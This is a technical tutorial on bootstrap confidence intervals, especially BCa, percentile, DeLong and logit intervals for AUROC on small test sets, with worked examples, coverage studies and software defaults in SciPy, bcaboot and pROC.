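The jackknife makes the BCa interval depend slightly on the metric's scale. $z_0$ is the same on every scale, but $a$ can change because it is computed from leave-one-out values. In the five-patient example, taking the logarithm of the average error changes $a$ from 0.085 to 0.095. This difference rarely matters with more than a few dozen cases. DiCiccio and Efron also give a version of $a$ that uses infinitesimal changes in each case's weight and does not depend on the scale.

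### DiCiccio and Efron's eigenvalue example

The best-known worked example of a BCa interval uses the same 20 patients. Its metric is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the two blood counts, which is the variance of the 20 points along the direction in which they spread most. The estimate is 1.68.

DiCiccio and Efron used a parametric bootstrap. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to the data and drew 2,000 new sets of 20 pairs from it, instead of redrawing patients. The replicates averaged 1.61 with a standard deviation of 0.52, and 1,179 of them were below 1.68. The share is $1{,}179/2{,}000 = 0.5895$ (the paper prints 0.593, apparently a slip), so $z_0 = 0.226$. The acceleration, 0.105, comes from a formula for the normal model, not from the jackknife. The steps for a 90% interval are as follows.

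| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $z^{(\alpha)}$ | −1.645 | 1.645 |
| Add $z_0$ | −1.419 | 1.871 |
| Divide by $1 - a(z_0 + z^{(\alpha)})$ | −1.235 | 2.329 |
| Add $z_0$ again | −1.008 | 2.555 |
| Convert to a percentile with $\Phi$ | 15.7% | 99.5% |
| Read off the replicate | 1.10 | 3.18 |

The standard interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, is 0.80 to 2.55. The BCa interval extends 1.50 above the estimate and only 0.58 below it. With $a = 0$, the percentiles would have been 11.7% and 98.2%, so most of their shift comes from the bias correction.

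Unlike the eigenvalue, the ratio of two variances has an exact interval, so it can show whether BCa is closer to the truth than the standard interval. In an example from the guide to bcaboot, the variances are estimated with 10 and 42 degrees of freedom, and the estimated ratio is 1. The exact 95% interval is 0.422 to 3.247. BCa gives 0.412 to 3.141, and the standard interval is −0.053 to 2.053, which includes impossible negative ratios.

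Both examples draw replicates from a known type of distribution, which is rarely available for a test set. When DiCiccio and Efron resampled the 20 patients directly, the BCa interval for the eigenvalue was 1.14 to 2.55, with an upper limit far below 3.18. Either limit might be the better one, since nobody knows whether the blood counts are normally distributed. But a resample can never contain a patient more extreme than the 20 observed, which keeps the upper tail short. DiCiccio and Efron also report that the small-sample advantages of bootstrap methods have been less striking when the analyst assumes no particular distribution.

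### What second-order accuracy promises

Efron conjectured in 1987 that the BCa interval had a theoretical advantage called second-order correctness. Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, confirmed this for a wide class of problems. He found BCa and the bootstrap-t the most promising of the seven bootstrap methods he compared.

BCa's advantage is in the accuracy of its one-sided limits. A 95% interval has two such limits, and each should miss the true value 2.5% of the time. As the number of cases $n$ grows, the error in that rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for textbook and percentile limits, but like $1/n$ for BCa limits. This faster rate is called second-order accuracy.

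The total coverage of a two-sided interval improves less than this suggests. The $1/\sqrt n$ errors at the two ends have opposite signs and largely cancel, so a textbook interval can miss 6% of the time on one side and 1% on the other and still have total coverage close to the intended level. In the correlation example, if the true correlation were at the textbook interval's lower limit, an estimate of 0.723 or higher would occur 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. If it were at the upper limit, an estimate of 0.723 or lower would occur 1% of the time.

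The theory also gives no guarantee for a particular $n$, because it describes how fast the error shrinks but not how large it is. At 25 cases, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.2 and $1/n$ is 0.04, but each is multiplied by an unknown constant, so BCa is worse if its constant is more than five times the other. *Some Notes Pertaining to Ch. 14 of E&T*, a set of course notes on Efron and Tibshirani's textbook, makes this point and then simulates several problems with known answers. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

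| What the interval estimates | Cases | Percentile | BCa | Bootstrap-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a normal distribution | 16 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| | 36 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mean of an exponential distribution | 16 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| | 36 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Variance of a normal distribution | 16 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | 36 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

BCa helps most when the estimate is biased and its standard error depends on the true value, as with the variance. It doesn't improve the interval for the mean of a normal distribution, where neither problem arises. For the mean of an exponential distribution with 36 cases, the percentile interval lay entirely below the true mean in 6.1% of samples and entirely above it in 1.5%. The BCa misses were more balanced, at 4.2% and 2.6%.

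With 16 cases, though, BCa's coverage stayed below 0.95 in all of these problems. BCa estimates its corrections from the same small sample, and the bootstrap replicates still vary too little. None of these metrics is an AUROC, and the coverage of an AUROC interval depends on the two class sizes and on how close the true value is to 1.

### The basic and bootstrap-t intervals

Software often reports two other bootstrap intervals alongside BCa. One of them, the basic interval, reflects the percentile interval around the estimate. Its lower limit is twice the estimate minus the upper percentile, and its upper limit is twice the estimate minus the lower percentile. This assumes that bootstrap replicates scatter around the estimate the way estimates scatter around the true value. Carpenter and Bithell (2000), in *Bootstrap confidence intervals*, a guide for medical statisticians, warn that the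 two distributions often differ markedly, so coverage tends to be poor, and that the limits can be impossible values. In the five-patient example, the basic interval is 0.8 to 6.2 days. Both limits are lower than those of the percentile interval, whereas the BCa limits are higher. For the thirteen-case AUROC of 0.90, the basic interval's upper limit would be about 1.1, above the maximum possible value of 1.

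The bootstrap-t computes both the metric and its standard error for every resample. It replaces the table of the t distribution with the distribution of $(\hat\theta^* - \hat\theta)/\hat\sigma^*$, where $\hat\sigma^*$ is the resample's own standard error. It had the best coverage in the simulations above, but its limits depend on the scale of the metric, and DiCiccio and Efron warn that it can be numerically unstable and give very long intervals. The instability is severe for an AUROC on a small test set. In the 18% of thirteen-case resamples with an AUROC of 1.00, the usual formulas give a standard error of zero, so the ratio has no finite value. BCa is more practical for this metric because it never divides by a resample's standard error, although its coverage is weaker elsewhere.

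### Replicates equal to the estimate

The formula for $z_0$ in DiCiccio and Efron's paper counts only replicates strictly below the estimate. That is harmless when ties are rare, but ties are common on small test sets because metrics take few distinct values there. MedCalc's *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* gives a simple example in which the estimate is 5 and the nine replicates are the numbers 1 to 9. There is no bias, yet the strict count gives a share of 4/9. Counting the tie as half gives 4.5/9 = 0.5, so $z_0$ is correctly 0.

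Counting only the replicates strictly below the estimate can distort an interval when many replicates equal it. *Package ‘bootBCa’* (Tibshirani, Leisch and Flater, 2014) gives an example that bootstraps the mean of two values, 1 and 2. A quarter of the replicates are 1, half are 1.5 and a quarter are 2. The 90% percentile interval is 1.0 to 2.0, but the BCa interval from R's widely used boot package is 1.0 to 1.5. The cause is the strict share of 0.25, which gives $z_0 = -0.67$ even though the distribution is symmetric. The half-count gives $z_0 = 0$ and restores the interval to 1.0 to 2.0.

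In the five-patient example, the strict count would change $z_0$ from 0.081 to −0.008 and the percentiles from 6.2% and 99.5% to 4.5% and 99.0%. A BCa interval for a metric with many ties can therefore depend on which count the software uses, so it helps to check before trusting the interval. The half-count removes most of the problem with ties, but the limits still move in large jumps when the metric takes only a few values. Tibshirani and colleagues recommend simpler intervals in that case.

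### How many replicates

Carpenter and Bithell report that most practitioners use 1,000 to 2,000 replicates for 90% to 95% intervals. They suggest 999 or 1,999, because the 2.5th percentile of 999 sorted replicates is then exactly the 25th value. BCa intervals don't get this benefit, because their adjusted percentiles almost never fall on a whole-numbered position.

BCa needs more replicates than the percentile interval because its percentiles may lie far out in a tail, where there are few replicates. In the eigenvalue example, only about 11 of the 2,000 replicates lay above the upper limit. BCa also calculates $z_0$ from a count of the replicates, which adds Monte Carlo error, the variation between runs that more resamples would remove. The Monte Carlo standard error of $z_0$ is about $1.25/\sqrt B$ when $z_0$ is near zero.

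Efron and Narasimhan's regression example shows both effects. The metric is $R^2$, the share of variation that a regression explains, which is 0.507 for 442 diabetes patients. In their slides, 2,000 replicates gave $z_0 = -0.327$ with a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.027, and another run in the guide to bcaboot gave −0.268. In three published runs of 2,000 replicates, the lower 95% limit was 0.422, 0.424 and 0.435, while the upper limit was 0.560 or 0.561 every time. The runs did not all estimate $a$ in the same way, but $a$ was close to zero, so random resampling probably explains most of the difference between them. With $z_0 = -0.327$, the lower limit is at about the 0.45% point of the bootstrap distribution, with about nine replicates below it.

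Efron and Narasimhan estimate a standard error for each limit without new resampling. They split the replicates into ten groups, recompute the limits with each group left out in turn, and apply the jackknife formula to the differences between the results. A program by Tibshirani and colleagues draws replicates in batches of 25,000 until the limits reach the precision the user requests or the total reaches 1.5 million.

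On a small test set, one replicate of a metric takes a fraction of a millisecond, so Hesterberg's figure of 10,000 replicates is a sensible minimum for BCa. If only a few dozen replicates lie beyond one of the interval's limits, drawing 100,000 takes little time.

### Defaults in SciPy and bcaboot

The Python library SciPy uses BCa by default, and its *bootstrap* documentation lists 9,999 resamples and a 95% confidence level as the other defaults. The source code counts ties as half and computes $a$ with the jackknife. When the user passes several independent samples, SciPy resamples each one separately and leaves out cases from each in turn to get a single acceleration, as a stratified AUROC requires.

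If every replicate is the same, as when recall is 1 on five positives, the jackknife formula becomes zero divided by zero. SciPy then issues a warning and may return NaN ("not a number") for the limits. Though inconvenient, this is less misleading than an interval of zero width.

Efron and Narasimhan described bcaboot in 2020 as a way to make BCa intervals nearly automatic. *Bias Corrected Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, their manual for version 1.0, gives no default number of replicates, so the user has to choose one. The program reports limits at 95%, 90%, 80% and 68% together, with a Monte Carlo standard error for each BCa limit. By default, it estimates $a$ by fitting a regression to the third of the resamples that drew the cases most evenly, then using the result to estimate how strongly each case influences the metric. Setting `accel = "jackknife"` restores the jackknife in step 4.

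For large data sets, bcaboot can leave out groups of cases instead of single ones, which saves time when the metric is slow to compute. In their slides, Efron and Narasimhan divide the 442 patients into 40 groups of 11, with two left over.

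## Computing the interval for AUROC

A BCa interval for AUROC needs the estimate, the bootstrap replicates, the bias correction $z_0$ and the acceleration $a$. AUROC is unusual in that the standard error and the acceleration can both be computed directly from one number per case, its placement value. The thirteen test cases with an AUROC of 0.90 are few enough to check every step by hand.

### Placement values

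The placement value of a positive case is the share of negatives scored below it, and that of a negative case is the share of positives scored above it. Ties count half. With $S$ the score of 1, ½ or 0 for a pair, as before,

$$V_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(x_i, y_j), \qquad W_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S(x_i, y_j)$$

The $V_i$ and the $W_j$ both average to the AUROC, because both averages cover the same 40 pairs. In the table, $\hat A$ is the estimated AUROC, 0.90.

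| Case (score) | Placement value | Placement value − $\hat A$ | AUROC without the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1.000 | +0.100 | 0.875 |
| Positive 0.6 | 0.875 | −0.025 | 0.906 |
| Positive 0.35 | 0.625 | −0.275 | 0.969 |
| Negative 0.65 | 0.600 | −0.300 | 0.943 |
| Negatives 0.5, 0.4 | 0.800 | −0.100 | 0.914 |
| Negatives 0.3 and below | 1.000 | +0.100 | 0.886 |

A case's score affects the AUROC only through these shares. If the lowest-scoring positive moves from 0.35 to 0.45, it passes one more negative, its placement value rises by 1/8, and the AUROC rises by a fifth of that, or 0.025. If it moves only to 0.39, it passes no additional negatives and the AUROC stays the same.

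### The DeLong variance

Suppose for a moment that the eight negatives are fixed and only the positives vary from one test set to the next. The AUROC is then a plain average of $m$ independent placement values, and its variance is the variance of those values divided by $m$. The same argument with the positives fixed gives the variance of the $W_j$ divided by $n$. Positives and negatives are independent samples, so the two parts add up:

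$$\widehat{\text{Var}} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(V_i-\hat A)^2 + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(W_j-\hat A)^2$$

This is the DeLong variance, which DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) prove in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics* that it is identical to the variance in the older "Mann–Whitney" interval when no scores are tied. At least one published comparison had treated the two as different methods.

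For the thirteen cases, the squared differences add up to 0.10625 for the positives and 0.16 for the negatives. The variance is therefore

$$\frac{0.10625}{5 \times 4} + \frac{0.16}{8 \times 7} = 0.00531 + 0.00286 = 0.00817$$

and the standard error is 0.090. The five positives contribute about two thirds of the variance.

The argument leaves out a small variance term for the interaction between particular positives and negatives. The DeLong formula counts this term twice, once through each class, because the placement values are themselves estimates, so its variance estimate is slightly too large on average. For these cases, the standard deviation of the replicates over all possible stratified resamples is 0.089, and the formula gives 0.090.

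The standard error is an estimate, and one case can change it a lot. The next table shows every value recomputed after moving the weakest positive as in the first example.

| Score of the weakest positive | AUROC | DeLong standard error | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.775 | 0.197 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| 0.35 (as observed) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.56 to 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.925 | 0.073 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
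| 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.035 | 0.69 to 1.00 |

A test set that happens to contain no difficult positive gets both a high AUROC and a small standard error. *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance* (Cleves, 2002) measures the average effect by simulating 5,000 test sets for each of 100 combinations of class size, class overlap and relative spread, then comparing the estimated standard errors with the actual variation in AUROC. With 25 or more cases per class and continuous scores, DeLong's formula, Hanley and McNeil's, and an older one by Bamber all gave standard errors close to the true values. With ten per class, the estimates tended to be too small, and more so the better the classes were separated. Standard errors from Bamber's and DeLong's formulas were too small even though Bamber's variance estimate is unbiased and DeLong's is slightly too large on average.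 This is because the average of the square roots is smaller than the square root of the average, and the gap grows when the variance estimate varies more.

In Cleves's article, the positive-class formula for the DeLong variance incorrectly sums over the number of negatives and uses the wrong placement function. The equation above is the correct version.

### The plain interval and the logit interval

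The DeLong interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 0.72 to 1.08, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Cutting the interval off at 1 doesn't correct the lower limit, which rests on the assumption that the estimate is as likely to be 0.18 too high as 0.18 too low. An estimate of 0.90 can be at most 0.10 too low, so large errors are mostly overestimates.

The logit interval uses the same calculation on the log-odds scale, which has no upper bound. The transformation is $\text{logit}(A) = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, and its slope at $\hat A$ is $1/(\hat A(1-\hat A))$, so a small error in the AUROC is multiplied by that factor on the log-odds scale.

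1. Transform the estimate: $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197$.
2. Convert the standard error: $0.0904/(0.9 \times 0.1) = 1.004$.
3. Form the interval: $2.197 \pm 1.96 \times 1.004$, or 0.229 to 4.166.
4. Convert each limit back with $e^x/(1+e^x)$, which gives 0.56 and 0.98.

The logit interval extends 0.34 below the estimate and 0.08 above it. Kampf and colleagues recommend using the logit transformation in practice. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, combine it with the DeLong variance because earlier studies had found that the plain interval has poor coverage in small samples. In their simulations, the combination kept its nominal coverage with as few as 63 cases in total, but thirteen is far below that.

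The method needs at least one misordered pair. If every positive outranks every negative, all placement values are 1, the DeLong variance is 0, and the log-odds of the AUROC are infinite.

### The acceleration without recomputing anything

For AUROC, the leave-one-out values that the jackknife needs follow directly from the placement values. Without positive case $i$, the other $m-1$ placement values remain exactly as they were, so

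$$\hat A_{(i)} = \frac{m\hat A - V_i}{m-1} = \hat A - \frac{V_i - \hat A}{m-1}$$

Dropping the weakest positive gives $0.9 + 0.275/4 = 0.969$, the value in the first table. For a negative case, the formula uses $W_j$ instead of $V_i$ and $n$ instead of $m$.

The leave-one-out values within a class average to $\hat A$, since the differences $V_i - \hat A$ add up to zero. The quantity $U_i$ from step 4 of the BCa recipe, computed within the class, is therefore

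$$U_i = (m-1)\left(\hat A - \hat A_{(i)}\right) = V_i - \hat A$$

So each case's influence on the AUROC is its placement value minus the AUROC. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates*, a paper on the variance of AUROC, reports the same link in terms of pseudovalues. A pseudovalue is $m$ times the full estimate minus $m-1$ times the estimate without the case. Here it equals $V_i$, so the jackknife and DeLong variances are the same calculation.

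With two classes, the formula for $a$ has to respect their different sizes. SciPy's source code uses

$$a = \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{\dfrac{1}{m^3}\sum_i U_i^3 + \dfrac{1}{n^3}\sum_j U_j^3}{\left(\dfrac{1}{m^2}\sum_i U_i^2 + \dfrac{1}{n^2}\sum_j U_j^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

where $i$ runs over the positives and $j$ over the negatives. The powers of $m$ and $n$ have a simple origin. An average of $m$ values has a variance of their variance over $m$, and a third central moment (the measure of lopsidedness behind skewness) of theirs over $m^2$. Each of those is itself an average over $m$ cases, which supplies one more factor of $m$. For independent classes both quantities add, so the fraction is the skewness of the estimated AUROC, and $a$ is a sixth of it, just as for a plain average.

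| | Positives | Negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of cubes | −0.01781 | −0.02400 | |
| Divided by class size cubed | −0.0001425 | −0.0000469 | −0.0001894 |
| Sum of squares | 0.10625 | 0.16000 | |
| Divided by class size squared | 0.00425 | 0.00250 | 0.00675 |

This gives $a = -0.0001894/(6 \times 0.00675^{3/2}) = -0.057$. The acceleration is negative because the low placement values lie further from the average than the high ones. A negative value means the standard error shrinks as the true AUROC rises. The weakest positive contributes −0.000166 to the total in the second row, so nearly all of the acceleration comes from one patient.

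The ordinary one-sample jackknife pools all thirteen cases and ignores their classes. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) defines $u_i$ without the factor $n-1$, which makes no difference with one sample because a constant multiplier cancels between the cubes and the squares. With two classes it matters a little, because the pooled jackknife divides each positive's difference by 4 and each negative's by 7, while the two-class formula divides by 5 and 8. The pooled version therefore gives the smaller class slightly too much weight, and its result is −0.059. The difference between the two versions is negligible here and smaller still in larger test sets, so either will do.

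### The bias correction when there is no bias

Each pair in a stratified resample is equally likely to be any of the original 40 positive-negative pairs, so the expected AUROC of a replicate is exactly 0.90. The same is true of unstratified resamples with any given number of positives, as long as both classes are present.

AUROC therefore has no bootstrap bias, but $z_0$ is usually not zero because it compares the estimate with the median of the replicates instead of their mean. The replicates here have a long lower tail, and many are exactly 1.00. Their mean is 0.90 but their median is 0.925, and fewer than half of them fall below the estimate. The name "bias correction" is misleading for AUROC because $z_0$ reflects skewness and ties.

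We first assume a round figure of 45% for the share of replicates below the estimate, counting ties as half. Then $z_0 = \Phi^{-1}(0.45) = -0.126$, and with $a = -0.057$ the BCa formula gives the following.

| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $z^{(\alpha)}$ | −1.960 | 1.960 |
| Add $z_0$ | −2.086 | 1.834 |
| Divide by $1 - a(z_0 + z^{(\alpha)})$ | −2.367 | 1.661 |
| Add $z_0$ again | −2.493 | 1.535 |
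| Convert to a percentile with $\Phi$ | 0.6% | 93.8% |

The 95% interval runs from the 0.6th to the 93.8th percentile of the replicates, down from the 2.5th and 97.5th in the ordinary percentile interval. About half of the shift comes from $z_0$ and half from $a$. With 1,000 replicates, about six fall below the lower limit, so another run could easily move it. With 10,000, about 63 fall below it.

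The thirteen cases are few enough to count every possible stratified resample, so the actual share can replace the assumed one. A resample's AUROC is below 0.90 with probability 0.353 and exactly 0.90 with probability 0.130. Counting half of the ties gives a share of $0.353 + 0.065 = 0.418$ and $z_0 = -0.208$, and the percentiles become 0.4% and 91.7%. DiCiccio and Efron's formula counts only the replicates strictly below the estimate, which would give a share of 0.353 and percentiles of 0.1% and 85.8%.

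| Interval for the thirteen cases | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DeLong | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Logit | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Percentile | 0.675 | 1.00 |
| BCa, assumed share of 45% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| BCa, actual share of 41.8% | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The BCa and logit intervals both allow for skewness, and their lower limits are nearly the same, although the logit interval needs no resampling. Both limits are well below the plain DeLong limit. The upper BCa limit is the 91.7th percentile of the bootstrap replicates, which is still 1.00 because 18% of the replicates are exactly 1.00.

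### When the number of positives is random

The DeLong variance treats the class sizes as fixed. In a series of consecutive patients, though, the number of positives is left to chance.

Kampf and colleagues, in *Modern Stochastics*, build an interval for this situation. They treat each test case as a random draw of a score and a class, which makes the AUROC a ratio. The numerator is the share of pairs that consist of a positive and a negative with the positive scored higher, and the denominator is the share of positives times the share of negatives. All three shares vary from sample to sample. Their joint variance comes from the theory of U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger groups of cases, and the partial derivatives of the ratio are used to convert it into a variance for the AUROC.

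The extra randomness in unstratified resampling makes no noticeable difference when both classes are large. The estimated AUROC is right on average whatever the number of positives, so varying that number adds no variance of its own. The overall variance is therefore the average of the variances at each fixed count. That average is a little higher than the variance at the typical count, because losing a positive raises the variance more than gaining one lowers it. For the thirteen cases, the standard deviation of the replicates is 0.095 with unstratified resampling and 0.089 with stratified.

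So an interval that allows for random class counts should be slightly wider than DeLong's, but the new interval is much narrower in small samples. In a simulation with 20 test cases, its average width was 0.19, compared with 0.43 for DeLong's. The AUROC estimates had a standard deviation of 0.108, so a correct interval would be about $2 \times 1.96 \times 0.108 = 0.42$ wide. Random counts can't explain the gap, since every simulated test set had ten cases in each class. In a second simulation with 20 test cases, where each case's class was random, the widths were 0.29 and 0.49, and the correct width was about 0.46. The new variance estimate is too small at this sample size, and Kampf and colleagues acknowledge that the interval's coverage suffers.

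With 2,000 cases, the average widths were 0.0412 and 0.0414. The pattern was the same on real data. For a model that predicted heart disease from electrocardiograms, 5,402 test cases gave an AUROC of 0.578 and an interval of 0.562 to 0.594 with either method. When the researchers cut the data to 100 patients, including those used for training, the AUROC was 0.378, with an interval of 0.229 to 0.527 by the new method and 0.214 to 0.542 by DeLong's.

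The DeLong variance is the better choice for a small test set, even if the number of positives was not fixed in advance. Someone who wants the interval to include variation in the number of positives can use unstratified resampling.

### What pROC computes by default

Many published AUROC intervals come from the R package pROC, often with its default settings. The default method is DeLong, according to the *ci.auc* help page for version 1.19.1. pROC uses the bootstrap instead for a partial AUROC, which covers only part of the curve, and for a smoothed curve, because its DeLong method supports neither. pROC computes the DeLong variance with a fast algorithm from 2014, which *Display and Analyze ROC Curves* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2025) describes as always faster than bootstrapping.

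The default is the plain interval. The source code of a 2023 release by Robin, Hainard and colleagues cuts off its limits at 0 and 1, so the interval for the thirteen cases would be 0.72 to 1.00. A reader who sees an upper limit of exactly 1.00 next to a DeLong label should suspect that the interval extended past 1 and that its lower limit is too high. The function returns missing values if either class has only one case.

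In a comment in the same code, the developers explain why pROC doesn't use the logit interval. They considered it but found limits about ten times tighter than the bootstrap's, which seemed unrealistic to them. The cause is probably the formula sketched in the comment, which uses the variance instead of the standard error and the normal distribution function instead of the normal quantile, 1.96. On the thirteen cases, it would give a half-width of 0.064 on the log-odds scale instead of the correct 1.97. The comment is therefore not evidence against the logit interval, which takes one extra line of code once pROC has computed the variance.

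With `method="bootstrap"`, pROC draws 2,000 stratified resamples and returns a percentile interval. It has no BCa option. Robin and colleagues say that 2,000 replicates are enough for only the first significant digit, and recommend 10,000 for the second. pROC returns three numbers, and the middle one is the median of the replicates rather than the AUROC of the original sample. Someone who copied that median into a results table for the thirteen cases would report an AUROC of 0.925 instead of 0.90.

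If the AUROC is exactly 1, both of pROC's methods return an interval of zero width. The pROC help page *ci* describes this result as misleading, and the software prints a warning.

To compute a stratified BCa interval, the analyst can pass the positives' scores and the negatives' scores to SciPy's `bootstrap` as two separate samples, along with a function that computes the AUROC from them. The analyst can also pass a single sample of case indices, which the function uses to look up scores and classes. The resampling is then unstratified and the jackknife pooled, and the function must handle resamples that contain only one class.

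## When an AUROC interval can be trusted

The thirteen test cases gave several 95% intervals for the same AUROC, with lower limits from 0.55 to 0.72. We can't tell from these cases which limit is best, because the true AUROC in their population is unknown. A coverage study draws thousands of test sets from a population with a known AUROC, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain the true value. The result is evidence for a method only under similar conditions, especially a similar number of cases in the smaller class.

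### The plain interval and the logit interval

*A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) compared ten intervals on simulated test sets of 40, 100 and 200 cases, half of them positive. Scores in both classes were normally distributed with the same spread, and the true AUROC was about 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

The plain interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 DeLong standard errors, had coverage of about 95% only in the easiest setting, 200 cases with an AUROC of 0.7. Its coverage fell to 89% with 40 cases and an AUROC of 0.9. The logit interval had coverage of about 95% at 100 and 200 cases, and up to 96% at 40. When a test set contains no difficult positives, the lower end of the plain interval can be above the true value, while the logit interval extends further down.

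According to Kottas and colleagues, Qin and Hotilovac reached the same conclusion in 2008 after comparing nine nonparametric intervals. They found good coverage for the logit interval and for one based on empirical likelihood, a method that reweights the observed cases. They advised against the plain interval, which the statistics package SAS nevertheless used for its ROC output.

Subgroups rarely have equal numbers of positives and negatives. The logit interval's median coverage across the settings was 95% when one class had twice as many cases as the other, and slightly lower when it had nine times as many. The published summary pools the nine-to-one test sets, which had 4, 10 or 20 cases in the smaller class, so it doesn't give the interval's coverage with only 4. At nine to one, median coverage dropped to 76% for the paper's own proposal, a formula that needs only the AUROC and the total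 number of cases. Nine negatives for every positive increase the total without adding much information about the positives.

In the simulations by Kottas and colleagues, coverage of the logit interval fell sharply when the positives had a wider spread of scores than the negatives, but this result looks wrong. DeLong's variance does not assume equal spreads, and it was accurate with 25 or more cases per class in Cleves's simulations, which also varied the spread. A wider spread among the positives should make the intervals slightly wider if the AUROC stays the same, but they became narrower. This would happen if the simulated AUROC was higher than intended, for example because the code mixed up variances and standard deviations. The drop in coverage is therefore weak evidence against the logit interval.

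With plenty of cases, the choice between a logit and a plain interval hardly matters. A blood marker measured in 90 patients with pancreatic cancer and 51 without had an AUROC of 0.86, with a logit interval of 0.790 to 0.911 and a plain interval of 0.802 to 0.921.

### Fewer than twenty positives

*Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* simulated test sets with 250 negatives and a varying number of positives, which are borrowers who default. The true AUROC was about 0.71. One set of simulations used continuous scores, and the other used a rating scale with 17 grades, which produces many ties. The table shows how many of the intervals from 100 simulated test sets contained the true AUROC.

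| Positives | Bootstrap, continuous scores | Plain, continuous scores | Bootstrap, 17 grades | Plain, 17 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 88 | 74 | 81 |
| 10 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 91 |
| 15 | 88 | 92 | 87 | 90 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 93 |
| 30 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| 40 | 95 | 95 | 88 | 90 |
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 95 |

With 100 test sets per row, each count has a standard error of two to four, so the dip at 40 positives may be due to chance. The shortfall at five positives is too large for chance to explain. With 15 positives or fewer, the bootstrap interval did worse than the plain interval in every comparison.

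In the paper's 100 test sets with five positives and continuous scores, the bootstrap interval excluded 0.5, the AUROC of a useless model, 62 times, and the plain interval excluded it 53 times. The Mann–Whitney test, an exact test of the same question, found a significant difference in only 43. Both intervals therefore make a model look better than chance more often than the data justify.

In one test set, all five defaulters had poor grades, so the AUROC was 0.952 and the bootstrap interval ran from 0.914 to 1.00. The true AUROC was 0.714, well below the interval.

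This study used the basic bootstrap interval. André and colleagues found that it had worse coverage than the percentile and BCa intervals in the vast majority of their comparisons. The table therefore probably makes bootstrap methods in general look somewhat worse than they are, although percentile and BCa intervals also have problems in small samples.

### BCa and the percentile interval

André and colleagues simulated test sets from the outputs of real models instead of textbook distributions. They used 12 tasks that involve classifying medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, with 19 models for each task, or 228 combinations. For each combination, they smoothed the model's raw outputs into a continuous distribution and treated it as the population. They then drew 10,000 test sets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 250 cases and computed intervals from 9,999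 resamples.

For AUROC, BCa had higher coverage than the percentile interval at all nine sizes, and every difference was statistically significant. With 228 combinations, even a small difference can be significant, so the tests are better evidence that BCa has higher coverage than of how much higher it is. The percentile interval reached 92.5% coverage for the typical combination at about 25 cases.

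This comparison used the micro-averaged AUROC, which turns each case into one row per class, marks the row for the true class as positive and the others as negative, and pools all the rows. Each case supplies exactly one positive, so a test set of 50 cases has 50 positives however rare the disease is. Most medical papers report the ordinary AUROC, for which a test set with 3 sick patients has only 3 positives. In a two-class task, the ordinary AUROC equals the macro average, which is the mean of the AUROCs for the separate classes. Percentile intervals had lower coverage for macro averages than for micro averages at every test set size. The comparison is therefore good evidence that BCa improves on the percentile interval for an AUROC, but only indirect evidence that it does so for a subgroup with few positives.

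BCa is not always better than the percentile interval. For the median of a per-image score, BCa's coverage fell as the test set grew, while the percentile interval's coverage stayed adequate. André and colleagues attribute this to the acceleration in their supplement. Leaving out one case moves a median only to a neighbouring value, so the leave-one-out medians take two or three distinct values however many cases there are. These values contain almost no information about how the standard error changes, and if the middle values are identical, the acceleration formula becomes zero divided by zero.

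AUROC usually avoids this problem because leaving out a case changes the AUROC unless the case's placement value equals it. But a very good model gives most cases a placement value of 1. The thirteen-case example has only three distinct placement values among its positives and three among its negatives, and one patient accounts for nearly all of the acceleration.

For the macro average of average precision, a metric that summarises how precision changes as recall rises, the basic interval did better than both BCa and the percentile interval. André and colleagues suspect that a known upward bias in the estimate is the cause, but they point out that the micro average should then have shown the same pattern, and it did not. They consider the percentile interval the most robust choice across all their settings and warn against accepting BCa only because it is the default.

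### Replicates that vary too little

BCa corrects for bias and skewness, but not for percentile intervals being too narrow in small samples. When there are many negatives, an AUROC is nearly an average of the positives' placement values, so the theory of averages applies. For an average of $m$ normally distributed values, a 95% interval with exact coverage extends $t$ standard errors to each side, where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution to account for estimating the standard error. A percentile interval extends only about $1.96\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$ standard errors.

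| Values averaged | Standard errors needed | Standard errors in percentile interval | Resulting coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.86 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.91 | 93% |

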